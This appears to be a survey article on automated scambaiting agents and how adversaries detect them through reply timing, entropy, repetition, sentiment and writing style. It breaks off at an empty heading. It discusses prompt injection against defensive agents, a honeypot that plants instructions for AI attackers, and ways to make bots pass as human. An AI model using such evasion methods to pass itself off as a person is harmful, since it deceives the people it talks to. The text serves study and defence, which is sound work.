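# Detecting and Exhausting Automated Conversational Agents Used for Defence

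## Conversational agents used for defence, and what their adversaries gain by spotting them

A defensive agent is an automated program that converses with an adversary to stall, study or identify it. The adversary may be a telephone scammer, an intruder writing to a company's staff, or another program. Most defensive agents practise scambaiting, which means talking to a scammer under a false identity to waste the scammer's time or obtain information. Amateurs and police officers have long done this by hand, often successfully. But Charnsethikul, Crotty and colleagues point out in *Puppeteer* that there are too many scams for people to keep up with. Programs can keep up, as long as the adversary believes they are people.

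In an invented example, a man phones and claims to be from a bank's fraud department. An automated agent answers as "Margaret", a 79-year-old retired bookkeeper whose character is defined in a page of text. He tells her that thieves have got into her savings and that she must move the money to a safe account at once. Margaret sounds alarmed and says she has to find her glasses. When he dictates the account number, she reads it back with two digits swapped, so he has to repeat it. She asks whose name the account is in, explaining that her son told her always to ask. After twenty minutes the man has gained nothing, while the defender has an account number, a name and a recording of the script.

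Margaret's persona is her biography and manner of speech. The swapped digits are a provocation, a move designed to make the adversary react in a way that reveals something or wastes their resources. If the man grows suspicious and asks her a question to test whether she is human, that question is a challenge. A cue is anything observable that is more likely to come from a program than from a person, or the reverse, such as an identical pause before every answer. The disclosure rate is the share of such calls in which the adversary reveals the information the defender wants. If the defender set up Margaret's telephone number only to receive calls from scammers, the number is a honeypot, a decoy meant to attract attacks so that the defender can observe them.

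### What stands behind the persona

In recent systems a language model plays Margaret. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. It reads and writes in tokens, units of roughly a short word or part of one, and the companies that rent out such models charge for every token read or written. The model typically keeps nothing from one reply to the next, so the defender's software sends it the instructions and the conversation again for each reply. Replies late in a long call therefore cost more than early ones, unless the software drops the older part of the conversation. Everything sent must also fit into the context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can take in at once.

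*ScamChatBot* (Acharya, Sautter and colleagues, 2024) gave its model all the earlier messages each time. Puppeteer passed on only the last eight turns, because a longer history can distract the model from what the scammer has just written. As a result, its persona may forget details from a few minutes ago, such as a son she mentioned.

The standing instructions form the system prompt, which precedes the conversation and is hidden from the adversary. It sets out who the persona is, what she should find out and what she must never reveal. But the adversary's messages also reach the model as text, and the model has no fully reliable way to distinguish its operator's instructions from those a stranger has written into the chat. Prompt injection exploits this by placing text in the model's input so that the model treats it as an instruction. A defensive agent is unusually exposed because its job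 is to read messages from hostile strangers and respond to them willingly.

### From recorded voices to language models

Lenny, an early telephone agent, does not have this weakness because it does not interpret what the caller says. Its software plays the next in a set of recordings whenever the caller pauses. Such a program can stall, but it cannot ask for the other half of an address after receiving the first. Lenny was still running when Charnsethikul and colleagues wrote, in 2024 or later. Netsafe, New Zealand's online safety organisation, launched Re:scam in 2017 to counter email scams. Charnsethikul and colleagues count it among the systems that use a machine-learning model trained on earlier scams to produce relevant replies. Re:scam attracted a good deal of attention and closed later that year for undisclosed reasons.

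The United States military research agency DARPA funded more ambitious work under its Active Social Engineering Defense programme, including a system called PANACEA. Social engineering means manipulating people into handing over money or access. *The Panacea Threat Intelligence and Active Defense Platform* (Dalton, Aghaei and colleagues, 2020) describes PANACEA as a pipeline for email, text messages and LinkedIn messages. It labels each incoming message friend, foe or unknown. In a hostile message it looks for the "ask", such as buying a gift card, and the "framing", the promised gain or threatened loss meant to make the victim comply. It infers a motive from these. A dialogue manager then chooses between wasting the attacker's time and seeking information, and a template supplies the wording. For instance, an attacker who wants a transfer gets a cooperative reply asking for the bank's name,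 the account number and the routing details. The designers reasoned that an attacker who expects a payoff will grant small requests to get it.

Independent evaluators tested the dialogue component without knowing whether they were writing to people or programs. PANACEA kept conversations going for an average of five turns over 15 threads. It scored 1.9 for human-likeness on a scale where 1 meant bot and 3 meant human, which was slightly below the midpoint but better than all four competing teams. The filter that ran before the dialogue component was about 90 per cent accurate, so an organisation that receives thousands of messages a day would still get hundreds of wrong labels. Dalton and colleagues therefore wanted high confidence before the bot engaged anyone, because harassing an innocent correspondent would damage the defender's reputation.

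Templates and specially trained models share a limit, in that they know only the scams their designers had in mind. Puppeteer was an attempt to get past it with a general model, ChatGPT, kept on course by a separate piece of software. The software first sorts each message from the scammer into six "intentions" (asking for information, offering help, giving information, raising an issue, refusing, and everything else) and assigns a probability to each. If the scammer has not given the wanted detail, it updates its estimate of what kind of resistance it is meeting. With P(s) as the current probability of resistance of type s, I(s) as the probability just read off the message, and m as the largest of those new probabilities, the new value is proportional to

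(1 − m) × P(s) + m × I(s)

and the software rescales the results to add up to one. A clear message thus counts for more than a vague one. In the worked example, a scammer asked for a phone number suggests that the victim give hers instead. The software puts "asking" at 0.88 for that message, and its running estimate for that type of resistance jumps from 0.19 to 0.67. It then picks a matching instruction for the language model. Fixed rules govern the rhythm: Puppeteer alternates between digging and chatting, digs at most twice in a row unless it is making progress, offers a false detail of its own after 12 fruitless turns, and finally falls back on small talk until the scammer leaves.

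Charnsethikul and colleagues tested this with paid participants who played the scammer, 22 for each combination of system and scam. None of the participants knew beforehand that the victim was a program.

| | Believed the victim was human | Gave an address | Gave a phone number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon scam, ChatGPT alone | 12 of 22 | 12 | 9 |
| Amazon scam, Puppeteer | 16 of 22 | 15 | 8 |
| Gift card scam, ChatGPT alone | 8 of 22 | 8 | 9 |
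| Gift card scam, Puppeteer | 14 of 22 | 15 | 11 |

Puppeteer did better than the plain model on nearly every measure. Charnsethikul and colleagues write that it did better on all of them, but the plain model got one more phone number in the Amazon scenario. The groups were too small for statistical tests. A larger concern is that the scammers were played by people paid three dollars, who had no money at stake and no experience of being baited.

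ScamChatBot tested a conversational agent on real scammers. Between November 2023 and March 2024, Acharya and colleagues posted about 19,000 decoy messages on X from six accounts. Each message complained of a lost password or a locked cryptocurrency wallet. More than 11,700 scammers offered "support". After filtering out verified accounts and genuine helpers, the researchers had a ChatGPT persona talk to 450 of them by email, Instagram and X. The persona pretended that its attempts to pay had failed, which led scammers to provide one payment account after another. On average, scammers revealed their payment details after seven exchanges, and they typically spent about an hour before concluding that the victim would not pay. Some demanded live video or a phone call as verification. The researchers estimated that 28.4 per cent of the scammers were probably using automated text generation themselves.

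Companies had meanwhile taken up the idea. The British mobile operator O2 released Daisy, an "AI granny", on 14 November 2024, according to the software developer Willison (2025), who found it hard to tell whether it was a lasting project or a marketing gimmick. Daisy turns the caller's speech into text, passes it to a language model with a "personality" layer, and turns the answer back into speech. Virgin Media O2 called it completely indistinguishable from a real person and reported that it had kept numerous fraudsters on the line for 40 minutes at a time. Ten weeks after the launch, Daisy had spoken to more than 1,000 scam callers, according to ISPreview's *O2 UK Reveals First Insights from AI Granny* (2025), and some fraudsters had begun to recognise it. O2 took this as a sign that fraudsters share information with each other, but it is also hard to reconcile with the claim that Daisy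 is indistinguishable from a real person. Whether Daisy still answers calls is unclear. O2 extended its scam-call protection to all customers in October 2026, and Jackson's (2026) account, *O2 UK deploys free AI-powered scam call protection for all customers*, describes automatic blocking but does not mention Daisy.

Apate.ai, by contrast, was certainly running in October 2026. The Australian company grew out of research at Macquarie University in Sydney. It operates thousands of agents of different ages, accents and languages, according to *Апате відправляє агентів ШІ під прикриттям* (Сизов, 2026, in Ukrainian). The agents answer calls and messages, follow phishing links and join social media groups. Telephone companies divert suspicious callers to them, and scammers also reach them by ringing honeypot numbers. The company says its agents have held 2.5 million conversations and wasted 17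 years of scammers' time, figures repeated in *AI bots waste 17 years of scammers' time* (Lacsina).

Those 17 years over 2.5 million conversations average about three and a half minutes each. 张's *“假扮受害者”“以骗制骗”* describes a pilot with the telephone company TPG that diverted more than 280,000 calls and used up more than 100 days. That is roughly half a minute per call, although the longest lasted 54 minutes. Most scammers evidently leave early, for whatever reason, and the well-known long calls are exceptions. 张 also cautions against crediting Apate with the 76 per cent fall in customer scam losses at Commonwealth Bank, one of its clients, because the bank introduced several other protections over the same period.

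Newer designs bring the agent closer to the ordinary user. *Scammers have met their match* (Barlow, November 2026) reports on a neighbourhood of AI grannies that people can set on unwanted callers. *AI-in-the-Loop* (Hossain, Puppala et al., 2026) proposes an assistant that watches a user's chats and, with consent, takes over once a running scam score passes a threshold. This agent impersonates a real person whose details the scammer may partly know, so a slip is more serious than it would be with Margaret. The system ranks possible replies by how well they keep the scammer engaged, minus a penalty for privacy risk. With stricter filters, the system leaked less personal information in the team's tests but was worse at holding the conversation.

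### Annoyance, attribution, attack

These systems serve different purposes. *Planting a Poison SEAD* (Canham and Tuthill, 2022), a paper on social engineering active defence, takes three categories from Offensive Countermeasures, an earlier school of security practice. Annoyance means wasting the attacker's time and resources, partly to deter them and partly because an attacker who stays longer is easier to detect and identify. Attribution means trying to find out who is behind the attack. Attack means running code on the attacker's system, to deter them or to help with attribution.

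| System | Main aim | Also serves | Last known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenny | Annoyance | | Running in 2024 or later |
| Re:scam | Annoyance | | Closed in 2017 |
| PANACEA | Attribution | Annoyance, arguably attack | Research system, 2020 |
| Puppeteer | Attribution | Annoyance | Research prototype |
| ScamChatBot | Attribution | Annoyance | Study ended in March 2024 |
| Daisy | Annoyance | Publicity about scams | Unclear in late 2026 |
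| Apate.ai | Attribution | Annoyance | Running in October 2026 |

Some of this is attribution only in a loose sense, because a payment account or phone number seldom identifies a criminal. It does give a bank something to block, which is what Apate's customers pay for. PANACEA comes closest to attacking the adversary, because its bot can send links that collect information about the attacker's computer. Running code on that computer would go further, and many countries' laws forbid private parties from doing so.

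The argument for using agents to annoy fraudsters is that this takes up their staff's time, which is scarce. According to ISPreview, fraudsters can dial huge numbers of people by machine but commit human staff only to the few who seem likely to fall for the scam. An agent that passes for one of those few keeps those staff occupied.

### What the adversary can do on recognising the agent

The simplest response for a scammer who spots an agent is to leave and move on to somebody else. An agent built for annoyance has already taken up some of the scammer's time and loses only the minutes to come. Early detection does much more damage to an agent built for attribution. If payment details tend to arrive around the seventh exchange, as they did for ScamChatBot, a scammer who sees through the persona at the third leaves the defender with almost nothing. In O2's blocking trial, 60 per cent of blocked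 calls led to another attempt within a minute, and the scammers often did not know that O2 was blocking them. Much of their wasted effort came from not knowing this, and scammers who recognise an agent can similarly stop wasting effort on it.

An adversary who stays and lies leaves the defender with information that is worse than none. In Puppeteer's gift card scenario, five of the 15 participants who gave an address gave a false one, even though the researchers had told them to stick to an assigned profile. Charnsethikul and colleagues argue that false details still have value, since repeated patterns can link scams to one another. That seems right for habitual lies, but it is less convincing when the adversary knows it is talking to a defensive agent and can steer the defender towards an innocent person's account. Commonwealth Bank feeds Apate's findings into its fraud controls in near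 real time, so a planted account number could harm a customer who has done nothing wrong. Checking the details helps. Acharya and colleagues passed the accounts they collected to PayPal and the cryptocurrency abuse database Chainabuse, which confirmed scam activity.

An adversary who studies the agent benefits more slowly. They keep talking to learn which questions the agent returns to, how it handles refusal and what it does when nothing works. One conversation reveals little, but every copy of an agent follows the same rules. Puppeteer's habit of volunteering a personal detail after 12 unproductive turns, for example, would be visible each time. Once the adversary has learned the rules, the defender loses the method and the value of future conversations. Daisy's callers seem to have started learning its behaviour within weeks. A successful prompt injection could speed this up considerably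 by getting the model to disclose its system prompt.

Finally, the adversary can make the agent waste its operator's resources. A resource-exhaustion attack makes a system use up compute, money or staff time without useful result, and it is called denial of wallet when the damage is the bill rather than an outage. Scambaiting is a good trade when a cheap program takes up the time of a human scammer, but not when the scammer is also using a cheap program and the defender is paying for tokens. Charnsethikul and colleagues concede that scammers who automate on stolen computers may not care about the waste, but reply that any capacity the agent ties up can't be used on human victims. This holds where capacity is scarce, as in a call centre with a fixed number of seats, but a program that can open another thousand conversations at almost no cost loses very little by continuing one with the agent.

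## Detection from timing and repetition

An adversary could detect Margaret by her pause of exactly two seconds before every answer, even if her life story were flawless. The adversary can observe the timing of replies without asking anything suspicious, so the defender's transcripts will contain no sign of the test.

Timing and repetition can reveal that a persona is automated. A program may reply faster than anyone can read and type, or after a delay that hardly varies. It may take as long to write four words as forty. It may answer at four in the morning, although the persona has said she goes to bed at eleven, or repeat a phrase word for word. When one defender runs many personas, a scammer who has written to several of them may get replies from all of them within the same few seconds.

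### Entropy as a test for bots

Entropy measures how unpredictable something is. To apply it to reply delays, the adversary sorts them into bins, such as "under 5 seconds" and "5 to 15 seconds", and works out the share p of delays that falls into each bin. The entropy in bits is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where the sum runs over all the bins. If five bins are equally likely, each p is 0.2 and H is 2.32 bits, the highest value five bins allow. Now suppose that 90 per cent of the delays fall into one bin and the rest spread evenly over the other four. The full bin contributes 0.137 bits and each of the others 0.133, so H is only about 0.67. Someone guessing the next delay would usually be right, which suggests a timer.

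This measure ignores the order of the delays. A bot that waits 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 seconds in strict rotation can fill five bins equally and score the maximum 2.32 bits, although anyone who has seen the cycle can predict every delay. Conditional entropy measures how uncertain the next delay is once the preceding ones are known, so it is zero for this bot. But in a short record almost every long sequence of delays occurs only once, which makes even random delays look perfectly predictable. The corrected version therefore adds a penalty equal to H multiplied by the share of sequences that occur only once, and takes the lowest result over all the sequence lengths tried.

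*Measurement and Classification of Humans and Bots in Internet Chat* (Gianvecchio, Xie and colleagues, 2008) applied both measures to spam bots in Yahoo! chat rooms. The researchers collected 1,440 hours of logs from 21 rooms in August and November 2007 and spent about 100 hours reading and labelling them. The logs held roughly 343,000 messages from people and 87,000 from 14 types of bot (16 types in the 2011 journal version, *Humans and Bots in Internet Chat*). The researchers measured the delay between a user's successive messages and the size of each message. They computed the scores over samples of 100 messages and set each cut-off so that about 1 per cent of humans would fall below it.

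The bots fell into four groups. Periodic bots posted at fixed intervals, and random bots posted at random intervals. Responder bots reacted to phrases in other people's messages. Replay bots also posted on a timer, but mixed in sentences copied from real users. The table combines the results for both months.

| Test | Periodic bots caught | Random bots caught | Responder bots caught | Replay bots caught | Humans wrongly flagged |
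|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay, entropy | 172 of 172 | 177 of 177 | 1 of 30 | 40 of 40 | 7 of 1,713 |
| Delay, corrected conditional entropy | 172 | 158 | 4 | 40 | 11 |
| Size, entropy | 138 | 41 | 8 | 0 | 7 |
| Size, corrected conditional entropy | 128 | 14 | 30 | 0 | 11 |
| All four together | 172 | 177 | 30 | 40 | 17 |

Together the tests caught every bot sample and misclassified 1 per cent of the human ones. A separate classifier trained on the bots' wording needed only 25 messages, but it missed most bots after their operators changed the texts. After training on the August logs, it caught 14 of the 51 periodic samples from November and 1 of the 40 replay samples. Once retrained, it caught all of them. The entropy tests needed no retraining because they were based only on human timing.

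The responder bots are the most similar to a defensive agent, since both write in reply to messages. Their delays looked human because they included the pauses of the humans they were answering. Message size revealed that they were bots, since they filled in templates and the length of one message partly predicted the length of the next. Unlike the Yahoo! researchers, a scammer knows when he sent his own message, so he can time the agent's delay without including human pauses.

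A scammer usually has too little data to use entropy well. Scammers gave ScamChatBot their payment details after an average of seven exchanges, far short of 100 messages. Seven delays sorted into five bins give at most 2.24 bits of entropy, and a real person can easily score much lower by chance. Entropy is therefore more useful to an organisation that pools the logs of many conversations than to a scammer in the middle of one.

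### Rhythm in language-model agents

A language model has no timer of its own, so any regularity in an agent's timing comes from the software that decides when to call the model. Recent studies of agents on the social platform Moltbook illustrate how misleading that regularity can be. Moltbook opened in January 2026 as a forum for AI agents only. Many of its agents ran on OpenClaw, a program that activates them at set intervals, typically every four hours or more. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) measured regularity by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their mean. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent scored below 0.5, which Li took as a sign of autonomous operation. Another 54.8 per cent scored above 1.0, which he attributed to people prompting their agents by hand.

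Regular timing is good evidence of a program, but *Form Without Function* (2026) suggests that irregular timing is poor evidence of a person. It examined the 100 busiest agents and counted comments as well as posts. Ninety-nine of them were irregular, yet their median gap was under four minutes, a pace no human could sustain. Li had left comments out because their timing depends on what others write, which is also how the responder bots escaped detection. His validation is also weak. After a 44-hour shutdown, every agent had to log in again, and his paper says in one place that irregular accounts returned first and in another that regular ones resumed before the human operators did.

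*What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) tested agents that operate web browsers, using four features meant to capture a pause while the model thinks, followed by a burst of actions. Removing all four did not reduce the share of agents detected. The rhythm may still be real, but other features may already capture the same information. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) compared six web agents and found that timing reflected the design of the surrounding system more than the type of agent. AutoGen had the longest gaps between events, probably because it calls the model for every action. If this carries over to chat, timing could help a scammer recognise a particular defensive product, since every copy would share the same design.

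### Too fast, or too slow

Absolute speed needs far less data than regularity does. *aCAPTCHA* (2026), a test meant to admit AI agents and keep humans out, puts a floor under human reply time. For someone who reads L tokens and types A tokens, the time in seconds is at least

L / 5.0 + 0.35 + A / 0.9

where 5.0 and 0.9 are reading and typing speeds in tokens per second and 0.35 is a minimum pause between the two. An average task in the test has 682 tokens to read and at most 10 to type, which takes a person about 148 seconds. *aCAPTCHA* calls this a strict lower bound, but people skim, paste and dictate, and the human times it compares with the agents' are simulated. Still, a 60-token answer that arrives three seconds after the question did not come from someone at a keyboard, unless they had it ready.

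A decoy that imitates a machine can reveal itself by replying too slowly. Timing already exposed older honeypots. *SoK* (2025), a survey, reports that network delays in systems simulated with the program Honeyd could be off by a factor of ten, and it describes timing as an unresolved problem for honeypots built on language models. *Honeyval* (2026) tested language models that impersonated web applications. Even the fastest took more than three seconds per reply, and the AI agents attacking them repeatedly cited slow responses and timeouts as evidence of a honeypot. But slower honeypots were not clearly detected more often, so the attackers may have cited latency without relying on it much. *InferD* (2026), which poses as an AI service without running a model, can instead reply too quickly, in milliseconds where a real model would need seconds.

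### Palisade's honeypot for AI attackers

Defenders can also use reply timing. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2025) looked for AI agents among the attackers of deliberately vulnerable servers run by their group, Palisade Research. The servers had ten internet addresses in various countries and accepted logins over SSH, a standard way to control a remote computer with typed commands. The servers' output contained planted instructions that a language model might follow but an ordinary attack script would ignore. A human attacker might also follow them, so the researchers used reply speed to tell humans from models.

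The researchers set the threshold by testing their own agents, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Over 173 responses, these agents took 1.2 seconds on average and typically less than 1.7. Attacking bots in general were faster, with a median of 0.69 seconds. Timing could therefore separate models from people but not from scripts, so the method depended on the planted instructions to tell models and scripts apart.

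In about three months, the honeypot recorded 8,130,731 interactions and eight possible AI agents. The paper describes two of these sessions. In one, the attacker reacted to a planted instruction and had a median response time of 1.72 seconds, which passes the timing test only after rounding. In the other, the median was 4.3 seconds and many responses took more than ten seconds, so Reworr and Volkov suspect a human who happened to comply. At least one of the eight was therefore probably a person.

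Nobody knows how many agents the method missed, since it would have counted any agent that ignored the planted text as a script. The 1.7-second cut-off is also out of date. Language models in *Honeyval* took several seconds per reply, which would classify them as human, although they were writing whole web responses and an attacker's commands are usually shorter. The count dates from early 2025 and does not show how common such attackers are now.

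### What Lenny's callers noticed

Lenny, the telephone agent made of recordings, is very regular in its timing and order. It has 16 recordings and plays the next one after 1.55 seconds of silence. After the sixteenth, it repeats the last twelve in order until the caller hangs up. If the caller says nothing for seven seconds after the opening line, it plays a "Hello?".

*Using chatbots against voice spam* (Sahin, Relieu and Francillon, 2017) examined how callers coped with this. The owner of one Lenny server had put 487 recordings on YouTube by November 2016. The researchers drew 200 at random, keeping the distribution of call lengths, and added a few interesting outliers such as an hour-long call. A commercial service transcribed more than 2,000 minutes of conversation. Only 59 of the 200 calls were scams. Most of the others were telemarketing, and some were appeals for donations.

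The calls lasted 10 minutes and 13 seconds on average. A typical caller heard 27 of Lenny's turns, enough to hear nearly the whole loop twice. The script repeated in 72 per cent of the calls, but only 11 callers, about 5 per cent, said they were talking to a recording or an automated system. Five noticed the repetition and concluded that something was wrong with Lenny. Seven thought he had dementia or tried to reach his nurse, and four asked whether he was playing a prank.

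Sahin and colleagues explain this by how the recordings fit the callers' scripts. Telemarketers and scammers want agreement so that they can move on to the next line, and Lenny's early turns are mostly a request to repeat something followed by several forms of "yes". His hesitations and false starts also make him sound like an old man, which gives the caller a ready explanation for everything odd that follows. Callers would not have that explanation if a younger persona told the same story twice in ten minutes.

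The 5 per cent figure is much weaker evidence of how often people see through Lenny. It counts only callers who said so aloud, not those who realised and hung up. The server's owner also chose which calls to publish, by criteria that changed over three years. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 callers recognise the recording within a minute and hang up, and the owner then publishes 50 long, entertaining calls. None of those 300 would appear in the published set. The selection could also inflate the figure, since calls in which a telemarketer discovers the recording make good videos and may be more likely to be published.

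The server's log, which includes calls missing from the recordings, lists 19,402 calls over 18 months, 78 per cent of which lasted less than two minutes. The remaining 4,094 averaged 5.6 minutes, little more than half the average in the published sample, and kept callers busy for over 385 hours in total. TechSpot's *Lenny is a chatbot that trolls telemarketers* reported that about 75 per cent of telemarketers realise they have been duped after about two minutes, which seems to be a misreading of the share of short calls. After examining the short calls more closely, Sahin and colleagues attributed many of them to faulty call forwarding and to automatic diallers that never connected a human, but they did not have all the recordings and give no detailed figures. The true recognition rate is unknown and may well be several times 5 per cent.

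### Repeated phrases and simultaneous replies

Agents that choose from a larger stock of replies repeat themselves less obviously, but an adversary who collects enough replies can estimate the size of the stock, as *InferD* concedes about its own. If an agent picks at random from N equally likely texts, a collection of n replies will contain on average

n(n − 1) / 2N

identical pairs. Twenty replies from a stock of 100 give about two pairs. With a stock of 10,000, twenty replies will almost certainly give none, but scammers who pooled 1,000 replies would find about 50. Sharing transcripts is therefore a powerful tool for the adversary, and O2's belief that fraudsters exchange information about Daisy suggests that it is a realistic one.

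When one operator runs several personas, their comments can also appear close together in time. Li found four Moltbook accounts that had written 131,399 comments, almost a third of those he analysed. On the 877 posts where more than one of them commented, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, and three quarters of the gaps were under a minute. This looks like one script working through a list. The four accounts' wording was more varied than that of ordinary accounts, which led Li to allow for several operators, but it did not hide the coordination.

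Timing and repetition can also reveal scammers' own bots. For *TBTrackerX*, Akhtar, Masood and colleagues posted bait on X in March 2024, such as requests for help with a cryptocurrency wallet, and received 4,452 replies from 2,647 automated accounts. The bots posted in bursts of 15 seconds to 5 minutes. Their replies often paraphrased one another, which helps them get past filters for duplicate text, but the meaning stayed much the same, with similarity scores of up to 0.97 out of 1. The bait was also repetitive, since each post was a short stock sentence followed by a long string of digits. Sellers of legitimate services stopped replying once they realised that the account was not genuine. The malicious bots reacted to keywords and ignored the context, so crude bait worked on them, but it might not work on a scammer who reads the account's earlier posts.

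### Random delays, daily schedules and varied wording

The obvious remedy is to make the agent wait. *Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues, 2025) combines random reply delays with activity windows that imitate sleep and separately delayed greetings from different personas. In text chats, waiting costs the defender almost nothing, because the model's provider charges for tokens, not time. A telephone agent must reply much sooner, because a caller will not sit through half a minute of silence.

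Random delays alone are not enough to hide a bot. Some of the random Yahoo! bots chose delays of 40, 64 or 88 seconds, and others drew any value from 45 to 125 seconds with equal probability. The entropy test on delays caught every sample. Human delays have a long tail, with many short gaps and a few very long ones, whereas these bots kept to a narrow range. Bots that vary their wording can also be detected. The responder bots swapped synonyms in and out of templates, and all 30 samples were detected from the pattern of their message lengths.

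Random delays can have the same distribution as human delays and still not vary with message length as human delays do. Suppose the scammer's message is 50 tokens long and the agent waits a random time between 15 and 75 seconds before replying. The human times below are calculated from the reading and typing speeds in *aCAPTCHA*.

| Length of reply | Person | Agent with random delay |
|---|---|---|
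| 5 tokens | about 16 seconds | 45 seconds on average |
| 60 tokens | about 77 seconds | 45 seconds on average |

A scammer who compares the delays before short and long replies will see that a person takes longer over the long ones and the agent does not. The entropy of the delays can't reveal this difference, because it takes no account of length. Any extra time the model needs to generate a longer reply is too short to look human. One model in *Honeyval* produced about 89 tokens in 4.3 seconds, some twenty times faster than a person types.

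The agent therefore has to calculate its delay from the length of the reply. A responder bot from the Yahoo! study already had a fixed typing rate in its configuration file for this purpose. In *Time to Talk*, Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky (2025) had a language model play Mafia, a game of hidden roles, in a group chat with people. The agent waited one second per word before posting, and a separate call to the model decided when it should speak. Over 21 games, its timing was close to that of the human players, though slightly less varied. Afterwards, 59.6 per cent of players correctly named the agent. With about eight players per game, guessing would have been right only about 15 per cent of the time, though *Time to Talk* presents the result as a sign that people struggled. Players rated the agent's timing higher than its overall resemblance to a human, so they probably didn't identify it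 by its timing.

A fixed typing speed also introduces a cue, because the delay rises in exact proportion to the word count. To create realistic timestamps for simulated conversations, *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) draws its users' typing speeds from a skewed distribution based on research into how people type. But it gives each user a single speed per conversation, so an agent that used the same method would still type at a constant pace throughout. A more convincing agent would vary its speed between messages, allow time for reading and thinking, and occasionally stop replying for twenty minutes.

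## Detection from sentiment and writing style

Even if the agent behind Margaret timed every reply perfectly, its wording could still sound wrong. Margaret might thank a man who has just insulted her, or react calmly to the news that her savings are gone. A scammer can notice this himself or run her messages through software that scores them.

### How software scores tone

Sentiment is the emotional tone of a text, usually placed on a scale from negative to positive. The simplest scoring programs look up each emotional word in a list of scores and add the scores together. If "terrible" scores −2 and "thank" scores +1.5, "That's terrible, thank you for telling me" scores −0.5, which is close to neutral, although a reader would see both fright and gratitude. VADER, a widely used program of this kind, also has rules for negation, capital letters and exclamation marks.

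*Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2025) combined VADER with a model that estimates how toxic (abusive) a message is. It also used Empath, which counts words in 194 categories such as affection and aggression.

A language model can also do the scoring. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026) had five people rate 36 replies on seven-point scales and explain their ratings. For each new reply, the software gave the judging model three of those rated replies as examples. The model's scores correlated strongly with human ratings for negative emotion (0.91) and empathic language (0.97), but much less strongly for how human a reply seemed (0.54).

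These tools can misread the texts an adversary wants to test. *Is AI Catching Up to Human Expression?* (2026) reports that emotion classifiers trained on human writing did much worse on text from language models, and that classifiers trained on model text failed on human writing. If the errors were consistent, an adversary could still use them to tell agents from people, but could not treat the scores as accurate measures of emotion.

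### Features that separate programs from people

A cheerful average tone is weak evidence of an automated agent, because some people are cheerful all day. How much the tone varies and whether it responds to events are more useful measures. Suppose replies from Margaret, an agent, and from a frightened person both have an average sentiment score of +0.3. After the man mentions the theft, Margaret's average falls to +0.2 and the person's to −0.6.

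There is little direct evidence on such reactions. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) cites interviews with teachers who had tutored students simulated by language models. The teachers found the students emotionally unresponsive and their language uniformly too complex for the learners they represented.

Style can be easier to measure than emotion. Common features include message length, average word length and the type–token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total. That ratio falls as a text gets longer, so the adversary should compare samples of similar length.

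Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026), in *HAL*, identified the conversational traits that best distinguish humans from programs. They used 557 games from a Turing test in which people chatted for five minutes with a human and a program. GPT-5 guessed which was which and gave its reasons, and the researchers condensed 2,735 of these reasons into 32 traits. A model then rated each conversation from 1 to 5 on every trait, and a simple statistical formula used the ratings to tell humans from programs with 77 per cent accuracy. Using 16 traits was almost as accurate as using all 32.

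Brief, casual replies had by far the largest weight, 1.37, so each extra point on the scale multiplied the odds that the writer was human by about four (e^1.37). Typos and uneven punctuation roughly doubled the odds, and signs of impatience raised them by about 30 per cent. Natural, idiomatic phrasing lowered them, perhaps because the programs used it often.

The weights reflect casual chats, so they may not suit someone like a retired bookkeeper, who would not be expected to type in lower case. The score also worked on medical conversations, where it ranked a human above a program about 91 per cent of the time, but the program was GPT-3.5, an older model.

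### Sentiment and Twitter bots in 2014

Researchers used sentiment to detect bots before these models existed. Dickerson, Kagan and Subrahmanian (2014), in *Using sentiment to detect bots on Twitter*, analysed 7.7 million tweets by about 550,000 users around that year's Indian election. People switched between positive and negative sentiment much more often than bots did, expressed stronger positive feelings and disagreed more with the prevailing opinion.

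Adding sentiment features raised the classifier's AUROC from 0.65 to 0.73. AUROC is the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen bot as more bot-like than a randomly chosen human, so guessing gives 0.5. Dickerson and colleagues describe the gain as a 53 per cent improvement, measuring both scores from 0.5. Northwestern Security & AI Lab's *Bot Research* (2022) calls the classifier "highly informative and accurate", which is generous, because it still ranked more than a quarter of such pairs the wrong way round.

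Subrahmanian's team later adapted the system for a DARPA contest and found all 39 bots among more than 7,000 accounts, with one wrong guess. The team used human analysts and a map of who followed whom, neither of which helps a scammer with a single chat window. The 2014 bots also pushed political messages and did not have to hold a conversation. Their flat tone is a reason to look for a flat tone in defensive agents, but the accuracy figures do not apply to those agents.

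### The computational Turing test

Pagan and colleagues tested language models on a task closer to chat. They had nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, write one-sentence replies to real posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit, imitating a particular user each time. Eight of the models were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the ninth had 70 billion. The researchers then trained a classifier on equal numbers of human and generated replies.

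When the prompt included a description of the user, the classifier was right at least 85 per cent of the time for every model on every platform. After the researchers' best efforts to make the replies more human, it was still right in 70 to 80 per cent of cases. The 70-billion-parameter model was no harder to detect than the small ones. Models trained to follow instructions were easier to detect than the versions without that training. This is a problem for defenders, because their agents have to follow instructions.

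It is less clear how much of this was due to emotional tone. To find out what distinguished the models' writing from people's, Pagan and colleagues trained a second classifier on measurable features. The toxicity score was among the most important features for nearly all models, and its importance grew on X and Reddit after the improvements. The use of positive and negative emotion words also continued to differ. The researchers therefore call affective language "the clearest marker of artificiality".

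In the improved replies, average word length was the strongest feature on all three platforms. The feature rankings come from the second classifier and do not show how far accuracy would fall without the emotional features. The study establishes that tone is hard to repair, but not that it accounts for most of the 70 to 80 per cent accuracy.

A scammer would also find it hard to copy the method. The classifier was trained on thousands of labelled replies from the same models it was tested on, and a scammer rarely has a labelled collection of one agent's messages.

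### Detectors in 2026

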